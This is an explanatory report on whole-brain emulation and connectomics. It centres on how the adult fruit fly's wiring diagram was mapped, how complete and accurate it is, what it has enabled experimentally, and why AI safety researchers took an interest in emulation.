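# Connectomics, brain simulation and whole-brain emulation: results so far and their use for AI alignment

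## What is whole-brain emulation, and why does it need a wiring diagram?

Whole-brain emulation would mean running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer. In the usual proposal, researchers preserve a brain, image it finely enough to see how its cells connect, and then build software that reproduces the brain's behaviour by reproducing how it works. Popular writing calls this "uploading". Nobody has done it for any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford, sets out the steps it would take. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) revisits the subject and assesses the field's progress.

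### Neurons, synapses and what passes between them

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It receives input from other neurons along branching fibres, and when that input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down a longer fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse brain about 70 million, an adult fruit fly brain about 140,000 and a larval zebrafish brain about 100,000.

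A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. It shows which neurons each neuron connects to and how many synapses it makes with each.

A wiring diagram leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and the small protein fragments called neuropeptides, change how neurons respond to their inputs, often over seconds or minutes and often beyond a single synapse. The same circuit can therefore behave differently in a hungry animal than in a fed one, even if no connection has changed. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and thought an emulation would probably have to include all their interactions, because they affect mood, learning and perception.

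### Emulation and simulation

A brain simulation matches a brain's outputs, and a brain emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. This report keeps the two terms distinct, although they are nearly interchangeable in everyday use.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. A system has state *x(t)* at time *t*. Its next state depends on its present state and the input *I*, so that *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and an observer sees the output *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A second system has state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if *F = f* as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A giant table of correct outputs could therefore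 simulate a system but would not emulate it.

No model of a brain could pass either test if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom get around this by pointing out that real brains are noisy. If the copy's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, the copy behaves in a way the original might just as well have, and it seems unreasonable to ask for a closer match.

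Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write new entries that convincingly imitate her style. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of her brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model lacks the information to do this because a diary captures very little of a brain's output, and many different brains could have written the same pages. Max Schons, who led the project behind the report, told the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, in 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they reproduce some human behaviour with a quite different architecture.

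Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from large functional modules, through networks of spiking neurons, down to individual molecules and quantum states. They assume that details below some level don't matter, just as one can emulate an old computer bit by bit without modelling the currents in its transistors. They call this scale separation, and they accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it. In an informal poll at their workshop, participants put the necessary level somewhere between spiking networks and the chemistry inside small compartments of each neuron. This was an informed guess, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

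They do set a floor, though, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they give five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all the neurons in the brain.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains its connections.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- It treats each neuron as at least a "point neuron", which ignores the cell's shape but does produce spikes. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold, is the standard example.
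- It runs at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets this minimum is only a candidate emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "faithfulness" for how well its predictions match the real brain, which is measured separately. Their report defines "whole" as 90% of the neurons, while the website defines it as 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

The five requirements leave out neuromodulation and plasticity (the changes in connections by which a brain learns), so a model could meet all five and never form a memory. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) uses its own stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulator systems, neurons with several compartments each, and a virtual body. No existing model meets this standard.

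### Why the wiring diagram is indispensable

Sandberg and Bostrom's approach rests on the hypothesis that one can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. This requires a list of the brain's parts and their connections, along with the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If the approach works, thought emerges when the model runs. Some understanding is still necessary, at least to know which data to collect, but the plan relies mostly on an enormous amount of measurement rather than a theory of the mind.

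Much of that measurement is the connectome. One reason nothing else can replace it is that a lifetime of experience shapes the connections in a *particular* brain, while the rules by which a given type of neuron responds are plausibly much the same from person to person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, therefore attributes most individual differences to the wiring. General neuroscience might one day supply the rules, but copying a particular person's brain would still require mapping that person's synapses.

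The wiring diagram also reduces the number of models that fit the data. A fly brain of 140,000 neurons has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons that could be connected, but only about 50 million synapses, so at least 99.7% of the pairs have no direct synapse between them. A modeller with the connectome can set the connection strengths of those pairs to zero at the start. With only recordings of activity, the modeller must infer the connections from which neurons tend to fire together, and many different networks can produce the same recordings.

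The last, practical reason is that mapping uses dead tissue, which researchers can fix, slice and image for as many years as the job takes. They have to record neural activity while the animal is alive, and preferably while it is moving.

A wiring diagram alone is not enough for emulation. It shows which neurons connect, but much less about how strongly one affects another or how either responds to a given input. According to the memo, emulation requires both the connectivity of the brain one wants to copy and a working model of its neurons, and even a perfect version of one is useless without the other.

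### Three capabilities, in 2008 and in 2025

The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues divides the work into three capabilities: recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building models from both. Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier divided it into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Their division did not include recording a living brain. They hoped that a good enough scan would reveal how each cell functions, and they made demonstrating this a milestone on their roadmap. Nobody has reached that milestone in general, so the 2025 report includes recording. Modellers now use recordings to estimate values that a scan doesn't provide and to check the finished model.

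| Capability | Around 2008 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | A few hundred neurons at once with electrodes, a few thousand with calcium imaging, hundreds with voltage imaging | Several thousand with electrodes, about a million in mouse cortex with calcium imaging, tens of thousands in larval zebrafish with voltage imaging |
| Mapping structure | The worm's whole nervous system; otherwise blocks of tissue of about 0.1 cubic millimetres | Whole brains of adult fruit flies; larval zebrafish brains imaged, with correction under way; about one cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex |
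| Modelling | Networks of up to 22 million fairly detailed neurons, with properties drawn from random distributions | Fly models that use the real connectome; worm models with simulated bodies; human-scale test runs with simplified neurons and estimated wiring |

Calcium imaging and voltage imaging both use proteins that light up when a neuron is active. The calcium signal is bright but slow, so it tends to blur separate spikes. The voltage signal is fast enough to show single spikes, but it is harder to record from many cells for long.

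In the modelling row, the number of neurons is a poor measure of progress. Sandberg and Bostrom already knew of a 2005 simulation with 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, which took 50 days to compute one second of activity. To save memory, the program generated connections afresh whenever it needed them, so the network did not copy any real brain. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that models were "not driven by scanned data". Models of the fly and the worm now use such data, which is a bigger change than any increase in the number of neurons.

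Recording has improved too. The number of neurons recorded multiplied by the sampling rate has grown about 100-fold since 2008. But nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain at the resolution of single neurons and single spikes. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Most of these recordings use calcium imaging at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Sessions last minutes or hours, and the animal is usually held still. Schons puts the share of neurons recorded at about 1% for the fruit fly and about 2% for the mouse.

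Neural recordings are less complete in the worm than in the fish, even though the worm has far fewer cells. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm swings its head and twists its body faster than current software can follow, so recordings from freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons.

For mammals, the gap between mapping brains and recording their activity will probably widen. Researchers can store dead tissue until they have more and better microscopes, but recording requires living tissue, which scatters light and is damaged by electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of ever larger brains without matching recordings, and conclude that someone will have to learn to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. They want to work this out first in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can both map the brain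 and record its activity.

### Why people in AI safety took an interest

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend, in keeping with broader human values. A misaligned system may be highly capable and still work towards something nobody wanted.

Emulation seemed to offer a way around the problem of getting human values into an AI built from scratch, because a copied human would already have them. The organisers of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a meeting near Oxford that Sandberg co-hosted, described emulations as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The announcement for the institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) expressed the hope that emulation could be sped up, so that aligned software minds would already exist to reduce the danger from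 unaligned AI.

A related hope concerned numbers. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from the observation that emulations, being software, would be cheap to copy. If there are people whom the world would trust to work on AI safety, or to oversee powerful AI systems, one could have thousands of each of them at the moment when such people were scarcest. And an emulation would be open to study in a way that no living person is. Researchers could stop it, read the state of every neuron, change one thing and run it again, which might teach them how human values and decisions arise in the first place. (Whether the emulated person would agree to this is another matter.)

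An emulation keeps a person's values only if it preserves whatever sustains them. That surely includes learning and emotion, which a minimal brain emulation may leave out. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person on long-term medication, recognisably the same but with altered emotional regulation and personality. Such changes would be a reason to hesitate before making ten thousand copies. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, so trust in one person need not extend to a population of her copies.

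Others objected to the research itself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would partly understand the brain before they could emulate it, and that any partial understanding powerful enough to matter would reach people building more capable AI. The Foresight Institute reported that earlier discussions had raised the same concern without reaching a consensus.

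Timing has weakened the original case most, however. Many people expect a human emulation to come after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The 2026 memo attributes this view to basically everyone who has thought about the matter. That is a sweeping claim, but the people who work on emulation say little to contradict it. Schons entered the field mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and writes that he is now less certain emulation can do so, given how fast AI is moving.

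If that ordering holds, emulated people will not exist in time to make the first generally capable AI safe. So far, researchers have produced complete maps of fly brains, maps of fragments of mouse and human cortex, faster ways of mapping, and simulated animals of varying quality. The question is whether any of these can help with alignment without the emulation that some of their makers were aiming for.

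## How was the fruit fly's brain mapped?

In October 2024, FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million synapses, all from one seven-day-old female. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how the consortium built the map, relying largely on other people's work. The images came from an earlier project at Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, and outside groups supplied the software that found the synapses and predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter, so errors from several separate projects carry over into the map.

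### One brain in 7,062 slices

The finest branches of a fly's neurons are about 40 nanometres across, too thin for an ordinary light microscope to tell apart. Electron microscopy can show them, but the electrons must pass through the tissue, so the tissue has to be extremely thin. For *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (2018), Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues therefore cut a brain into slices, imaged each slice and reassembled the images by computer.

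Researchers first soaked several fly brains in glutaraldehyde, which fixes the tissue in place, and then in compounds of osmium and uranium, heavy metals that make cell membranes stand out. Next they replaced the water in the tissue with resin and let the resin harden. Damage at this stage would have wasted years of later work, so they X-rayed the blocks and picked one without visible defects. Over about three weeks, they cut that block with a diamond knife into 7,062 slices, each 35 to 40 nanometres thick.

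The slices sat on thin plastic film, usually three to a metal grid. The team lost twelve slices: four during cutting, six when the film on two grids tore, and two when the electron beam hit debris. The widest gaps were three slices, or about 0.12 micrometres, and people can usually follow a fibre across a gap that size. Three teams independently traced the same neuron through one such gap and four single missing slices. They agreed on all its main branches and differed only in a few fine twigs that some teams missed.

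Imaging took about 16 months. Each camera covered a patch only 8 micrometres wide, so the process produced about 21 million images, or 106 terabytes of data.

Software then fitted these images together, a step called alignment. It matched features where neighbouring images overlapped, then matched each slice to the slices above and below. Brain tissue looks much the same from place to place, so some matches were false, and the software discarded those that disagreed with the matches around them. It also found that about 250 slices were out of order, and worked out the correct sequence by checking which slices had the most features in common. To check the alignment, Zheng and colleagues looked at neurons that people had already traced. Real fibres bend gradually, so a sudden sideways jump at one slice suggests a misalignment. The typical jump was under a tenth of a micrometre.

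None of these checks revealed that the images showed the brain mirrored. Members of the FlyWire consortium noticed this later when they examined a small structure that differs between the fly's left and right sides and found the wrong cells on each side. FlyWire corrected the labels but for technical reasons could not flip the images, which still show the brain reversed.

### From images to neurons

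Zheng and colleagues traced neurons by hand, clicking through the slices one by one. For one well-studied class of neuron, they traced about 120 micrometres of fibre an hour, including time for checks. The fly's brain contains about 149 metres of fibre, so tracing all of it at that speed would take more than 600 person-years.

FlyWire first traced the neurons with software. One neural network realigned the images more precisely, and another marked the boundaries between cells. A third program then joined the pieces that seemed to belong to the same cell. This automated tracing, called segmentation, can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different cells into one.

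Both mistakes are easy to make in a fly because a very thin fibre that runs parallel to the cut may appear in only one or two slices. Each image shows detail down to 4 nanometres, but each slice is about 40 nanometres thick. *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics* argues that this makes complete tracing from slices problematic in flies, even where the method is good enough for mice. Dorkenwald and colleagues reply that better software has since made up for this. Even so, the first segmentation contained millions of errors, according to *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*, an article from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that took part in the project.

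People then corrected errors in the segmentation, a step called proofreading. Fly laboratories first proofread the neurons they wanted to study. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge, including staff at two companies, later proofread most of the rest. Volunteers also helped, many of them top players of Eyewire, an online neuron-tracing game. Newcomers practised on a copy of the data and had to pass a test before they could edit the real map.

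The central teams first corrected every piece in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus, since each of these should be one neuron. They then corrected the remaining pieces with at least 100 synapses, starting with those that had the most. Among pieces with fewer than 100 synapses, they corrected only those with at least one strong connection.

The published version took 3,013,513 edits averaging 79 seconds each, or about 33 person-years of 2,000 hours. Dorkenwald and colleagues call the figure a rough estimate because they timed only some of the work and many scientists mixed proofreading with their own analysis.

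To test the result, Dorkenwald and colleagues mixed 826 randomly chosen neurons into a batch that expert proofreaders were reviewing for other reasons, without telling them which neurons were part of the test. The original versions scored 99.2% by volume against the corrected ones. Measuring by volume understates the missing connections, because most of a neuron's volume is in its thick branches, while most of its incoming synapses are on thin twigs. Proofreaders added twigs only when they happened to notice them or when someone asked for them. About 94% of the sites that send signals belong to a proofread neuron, but only 45% of the sites that receive them do. Raising that 45% to 50% would require checking over 700,000 more fragments, so the team expects any large improvement to come from better images and software.

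### Synapses, cell types and transmitters

Another neural network, built by Buhmann and colleagues, searched the images for synapses. They trained it on three small cubes of tissue from one part of the brain, which contained 1,965 synapses. It detected about 244 million possible synapses across the whole brain. FlyWire removed duplicates, low-confidence detections and any that fell outside the segmented cells, which left about 130 million. The published map includes only the 54.5 million with a proofread neuron on both sides.

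Nobody has checked these synapses one by one, and the network is less accurate in cells unlike those it trained on, particularly sensory neurons. To reduce the effect of false synapses on their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore any connection with fewer than five synapses, a cut-off they describe as "reasonable but arbitrary". The network may well detect one false synapse between two neurons, but it is much less likely to detect five if its errors are independent. The cut-off surely also removes some real connections.

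Researchers then sorted the neurons into types. Fly brains are alike enough that they can often find the same neuron on both sides of a brain and in different flies. In *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes reveals principles of circuit stereotypy and variation*, Schlegel and colleagues compared the neurons in FlyWire's two hemispheres with each other and with those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The full FlyWire map now has more than 8,400 types.

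Comparing brains also reveals classification errors, since a cell type defined from one animal may not fit another. Matching FlyWire to the earlier map led researchers to revise more than 44% of cell types. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, later matched FlyWire to a male fly and revised the types of only about 4% of its neurons, so the classification seems to be becoming more stable.

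Finally, the map needed each neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses. People cannot reliably identify the transmitter from the images, but a neural network can detect subtle differences in how synapses look. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein and colleagues trained a network on 3,025 neurons whose transmitter was already known. It chose correctly among six transmitters for 87% of individual synapses, and for 94% of neurons when it took a majority vote of each neuron's synapses. The vote assumes that each neuron releases only one of the six, but some fly neurons release more than one.

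If the 94% accuracy held across the brain, about 8,000 neurons would be labelled with the wrong transmitter. The wiring alone does not show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners, so modellers infer this from its transmitter. They generally treat acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. One wrong label can therefore reverse the effect of every connection a neuron makes in a model.

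### Why other counts circulate

FlyWire released the map in stages. In June 2023, a preprint by Dorkenwald and colleagues described the first public version, which had 127,978 neurons and 53 million synapses. It lacked about 8,000 light-sensing cells, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* puts its optic lobes, the large visual areas behind the eyes, at about 80% complete. The often-repeated "125,000 neurons" is most likely this version's count rounded down. The count of 139,255 neurons comes from the next version, which includes proofreading up to 30 September 2023, according to *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*. The rounded figure of "50 million synapses" fits either version.

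Counts of *connections* differ for another reason. A connection includes all the synapses from one neuron to another, which can number from one to more than a thousand. MRC LMB gives "over 15 million" connections, presumably counting every pair of neurons with at least one synapse between them. With the five-synapse cut-off, the count is 2.7 million.

### From part of a brain to a whole nervous system

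FlyWire was the third of five major fly maps.

| Map | Published | What it covers | Neurons | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain | 2020 | Part of an adult female's brain | About 25,000, some cut off at the edges | Most of the visual areas, the lowest part of the brain and much of one side |
| Larva | 2023 | The brain of a newly hatched larva | 3,016 | The nerve cord |
| FlyWire | October 2024 | The whole brain of an adult female | 139,255 | The nerve cord |
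| BANC | June 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of one adult female | 155,916 | The outermost visual layer and many connections |
| Male | September 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of one adult male | 166,691 | Some sensory and motor neurons |

The hemibrain team instead used an ion beam to shave a very thin layer off a block of tissue, imaged the exposed surface with a microscope, and repeated the process. The images had a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction, which makes thin fibres easier to follow, but the method was slower and more expensive. Proofreading took 50 person-years, more than FlyWire needed for the whole brain. The hemibrain soon became a standard resource for fly researchers, and FlyWire relied on it to identify many of its neurons.

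The larval map came later but covers a much simpler animal. It showed that researchers could map an insect's entire brain, in this case one with about half a million synapses. FlyWire then mapped the whole brain of an adult, which can walk, fly, court and form long-term memories. Because this map includes both sides of the brain and the fibres that enter and leave it, researchers could follow a pathway from the eye to the neurons that carry the brain's commands to the body.

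The circuits that move a fly's legs and wings are in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. About 1,300 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the cord, and ascending neurons carry signals the other way. FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so it includes only the parts of these neurons that lie in the brain.

Other teams had mapped nerve cords from other flies, so researchers tried to link those maps to the map of the brain. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* matched neurons across three datasets. This can work because flies are so similar, but the result is a composite of several animals, including both sexes, so it cannot show how any one animal's brain and cord were connected.

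*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presented the first map to join the brain and nerve cord in a single female fly, called BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord). The team collected 7,010 slices on a long tape, and 155 proofreaders spent about 38.6 person-years correcting the segmentation. The team also identified the muscles that many of the motor neurons control and the body parts that many sensory neurons serve. Researchers can now follow a signal from a leg, for example, up to the brain and back down to a muscle in the same animal.

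In BANC, only 18% of detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, compared with about 42% in FlyWire (54.5 million of 130 million). Some of BANC's 155,916 neurons are also only roughly proofread.

The male map is more complete. Berg and colleagues released it as a preprint in October 2025, and *Cell* published the final version in September 2026. Seven machines imaged the tissue over 13 months, using a faster form of the hemibrain's method, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. Berg and colleagues counted nuclei to check for missing neurons, and found that 98.9% of neuronal nuclei belonged to a proofread cell. They identified both partners for 40.1% of the 312 million detected synapses, or 125 million connections, the figure Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* for Google, which did the segmentation. The total is more than twice FlyWire's,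 but it includes the nerve cord and comes from different images and software, so it doesn't show that males have more synapses.

The male map links the brain to the nerve cord. It also allowed the first detailed comparison of a whole male brain with a female one, which revealed more than 300 cell types found in only one sex.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Some of what an emulation needs is missing from these maps entirely, and some is there only in part.

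Some neurons connect through electrical synapses, tiny channels that pass current directly from cell to cell. Zheng and colleagues did not try to find these, because their images are probably not sharp enough, and FlyWire includes only chemical synapses. The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* does include electrical ones.

**Neuromodulators and their receptors.** The transmitter predictions cover dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (a related chemical in insects), so the map shows which neurons probably release them. It doesn't show where the chemicals spread or which cells have receptors for them. It also omits most neuropeptides, though Bates and colleagues matched many of BANC's hormone-releasing cells to the peptides they produce.

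Modellers usually assume that a connection with twice as many synapses is twice as strong. This is a useful guess, but Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse in a fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Some inhibition also weakens other inputs rather than subtracting from them, and synapse counts alone don't show this.

The map shows each neuron's shape but not the ion channels in its membrane, which determine when it fires and how quickly it recovers. Some large neurons have sections that work partly independently, so treating each cell as one unit can be wrong. The visual neuron CT1, for example, receives strong connections from 5,080 neurons and sends them to 6,399. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest it may make more sense to model such a cell as many separate units. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are also mostly missing because proofreaders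 corrected only a few of them.

**Change over time.** Each map shows one fly at the moment it died. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, lists age, bodily state and learning among the things researchers could compare using future fly maps. They would have to compare different flies, since nobody can map the same fly before and after it learns. The differences between flies may also be hard to interpret. FlyWire and the hemibrain mostly agree on strong connections, but the main neurons of the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells, vary greatly between brains.

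## What has the fruit fly map made possible?

The maps have changed the order in which fly biologists work. Before FlyWire, a laboratory studying a behaviour usually started with the neurons its genetic tools could reach. It switched them on or off, watched what the fly did, and then had to work out which other cells took part. Someone had to trace each of those cells by hand, so studies stayed small. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for this reason, an earlier comparison of two flies covered only the first stages of the smell system.

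A researcher choosing which neuron to test next can now look up a neuron's connections in Codex, FlyWire's browser tool, instead of tracing them. Another tool, NeuronBridge, compares the neuron's shape with microscope pictures of existing fly strains, each of which gives geneticists access to only a few kinds of cell. If a strain matches, the researcher can use it to breed flies in which light switches that cell on or off, a technique known as optogenetics.

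By FlyWire's count, its users have contributed more than 100,000 cell labels. Later maps also rely heavily on earlier ones. Bates and colleagues labelled 147,846 of BANC's neurons by matching them to cell types from other maps or the literature, whereas earlier teams had to classify most neurons from scratch.

### How a walking fly stops

Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, used the map to work out how a fly stops walking. They began with a traditional search, using light to activate different neurons in the lower part of the brain, near its outputs to the body. Flies from eleven strains stopped walking without other obvious movement problems, and the team attributed this to three kinds of neuron, named Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake.

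The team then activated each of these together with neurons that make flies walk. Brake stopped every kind of walking, while Foxglove and Bluebell had narrower effects. A neuron called P9 makes flies walk forward while turning. When the team activated it along with Foxglove, the flies stopped moving forward but kept turning, so they spun on the spot. When the team activated it with Bluebell, they mostly stood still. With BPN, which makes flies walk straight, Foxglove slowed the flies and Bluebell had no clear effect.

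The map showed that none of the stopping neurons connects directly to P9 or BPN, so they had to act on cells further along the circuit. To find those cells, Sapkal and colleagues used a simple simulation of the whole brain, built from FlyWire's connections. It suggested two descending neurons, oDN1 and BDN2. In the simulation, P9 excites oDN1, BPN excites BDN2, and Foxglove inhibits both. Bluebell inhibits most of the descending neurons that P9 excites, but has little effect on BDN2.

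If this was right, oDN1 and BDN2 should make flies walk. The team bred strains in which they could control each neuron with light. Switching on either one made standing flies walk, even after the team had removed the flies' heads. Switching off BDN2 slowed walking flies, but switching off oDN1 did not. In recordings from three flies, BDN2's activity rose and fell with forward speed but not with turning. The prediction therefore held well for BDN2, but the evidence for oDN1 is weaker because flies don't seem to need it for ordinary walking.

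The map also suggested when a fly would use these neurons. The inputs to Foxglove and Bluebell led back to the cells that taste sugar, and the simulation predicted that activating those cells would activate Foxglove strongly but Bluebell only weakly. Recordings from hungry flies matched this prediction. The team then let hungry flies choose between plain paper and paper with dried sugar on it. Normal flies spent most of their time on the sugar, but flies with Foxglove switched off did not. Switching off Bluebell made no difference.

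In a second test, with a drop of sugary gel, flies with *either* neuron switched off made shorter stops at the food. In the simulation, Bluebell had almost no role in feeding. Sapkal and colleagues suggest the results differ because flies change how they move after finding food, which the simulation doesn't include.

It was also partly wrong about Brake. It predicted that Brake would inhibit BDN2 only weakly, yet real flies stopped completely. FlyWire's map ends at the neck, so the rest of the explanation was probably in the nerve cord. To check, the team activated a neuron that makes even headless flies walk backwards. When they also activated Brake, the flies stayed still. Further tests showed that Brake stiffens the joints of whichever legs are on the ground. Flies use Brake while grooming, when they stand on some legs and clean themselves with others. Dusty flies with Brake switched off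 kept interrupting their grooming to walk, and headless ones often lost their balance.

### What the map adds to a discovery

In the halting study, scientists found the neurons through a conventional search and used the map to form a hypothesis about how they worked. Sometimes researchers can also find neurons to study in the map itself. FlyWire's classification, for example, includes 4,581 new cell types. "Every one of those cell types is a question," Sebastian Seung, who co-leads the project, says in Scientific American's *Largest Brain Map Ever Reveals Fruit Fly’s Neurons in Exquisite Detail* (2024).

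The review *Connectomes* describes several cases where a question of this kind led to an experiment. One concerns the TuTuA neurons, which link visual areas on the two sides of the brain. The map revealed two subtypes with opposite wiring. Each receives input from one kind of object-detecting neuron and inhibits the other kind. This looked like a switch between two streams of information about fly-sized objects. The TuTuA neurons also connect to cells that promote aggression, which suggested that an aggressive state might control the switch. Researchers later triggered aggression with light and found that the behaviour depended on this circuit.

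Work on another neuron, LT52, which nobody had described before the map, is less advanced. LT52 receives signals that start in the front legs, and its wiring would allow it to inhibit cells that steer the fly towards moving objects. Researchers therefore proposed that it stops a grooming fly from turning towards its own leg. Recordings show that LT52 responds to the fly's own movements, which fits the proposal, but the decisive test would be to switch cells in the pathway on and off.

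The review calls connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding how brains work, and these cases support that view. A map can reduce a huge number of possible circuits to a few worth testing, but it doesn't show what a circuit does in a living animal at a given moment. Foxglove, for example, responded more strongly to sugar signals in starved flies than in fed ones.

### How alike are two flies?

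All this work assumes that a circuit in one fly also exists in others. Schlegel and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing FlyWire's two hemispheres with the hemibrain.

Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99% of the hemibrain's neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. Cell types were less consistent. Of the 5,235 types that the hemibrain team had defined by shape, 56% reappeared clearly and another 13% did so after some merging or splitting. Schlegel and colleagues could not find the remaining 32% with confidence, probably mostly because the original classification had treated one fly's quirks as differences between types. Under their new definition, neurons form one cell type if each resembles a particular set of cells in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other cell in its own.

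The team then compared the connections between cell types. Only 53% of the connections in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire, but those with more synapses were much more likely to appear. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of FlyWire's brain. For connections with more than ten synapses, the chance was over 90%. These stronger connections are 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses.

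Even when a connection recurs, its strength can vary considerably. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. Some of this variation comes from mapping errors. Schlegel and colleagues simulated missed and false synapses, and concluded that a difference of 30% or less between two connections could be due to such errors alone.

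One or two maps may therefore be enough to model a typical fly, if the behaviour of interest depends mainly on strong connections. Copying a particular fly would probably require a more accurate map than any made so far, because with current maps researchers often cannot tell whether a weak connection is specific to one animal or a mapping error.

It is also unclear how much these differences matter. The two sides of the FlyWire brain shared only about 60% of their connections, not much more than two different flies did. Both sides have the same genes and had nearly the same experiences, so much of the variation is probably measurement error or chance during development. A copy with errors in those connections might still behave like the original. But Schlegel and colleagues warn that weak connections may contribute to brain function, and nobody has shown which ones could safely be left out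 of a copy.

The clearest individual difference was in the mushroom body. FlyWire's fly had about 2,590 Kenyon cells, the region's main neurons, on each side, while the hemibrain had 1,917. One subtype was almost twice as common. Schlegel and colleagues suggest diet as a possible cause, because a lack of protein during the larval stage can increase the number of these cells. (Scientific American reported the opposite, that hunger may have left the hemibrain fly with fewer.)

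FlyWire's fly seems to have compensated for the extra cells. Each cell of the common subtype received input from about six kinds of smell neuron rather than nine, and also less inhibition, so the balance between excitation and inhibition stayed about the same. Two brains can thus differ in cell number and wiring and perhaps still do much the same job. But a modeller who wanted to reproduce one fly's memories would have to get these details right for that fly.

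### Control loops between the nervous system and the body

BANC joins the brain to the nerve cord, so Bates and colleagues could ask which sensory neurons have the most direct effect on each part of the body. To estimate this, they simulated a constant signal entering one neuron and spreading through the network until activity settled. Each neuron's activity was the sum of its inputs' activity, with each input weighted by its share of the synapses the neuron receives. The logarithm of the final activity, plus a constant, gave the first neuron's "influence" on every other neuron. The method is fast enough that the team calculated about 24 billion of these scores.

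The strongest influences were mostly local. Sensory neurons in the fly's throat, for example, have the strongest influence on the throat's motor neurons. Throat movements then change what those sensory neurons detect, which completes a loop. Bates and colleagues found similar loops in almost every part of the body, linked by weaker, longer connections. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the throat and might slow feeding as the crop fills.

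Many neurons that run between the brain and the nerve cord fall into groups that seem to serve particular behaviours, such as walking, feeding, grooming or escape. One descending neuron, DNg27, connects to motor neurons that power the wings and to cells that release a hormone to free stored energy. It could therefore make the fly beat its wings harder while supplying the extra energy needed. Most of these roles are guesses from the wiring, since researchers already knew the function of only 9.3% of the neurons.

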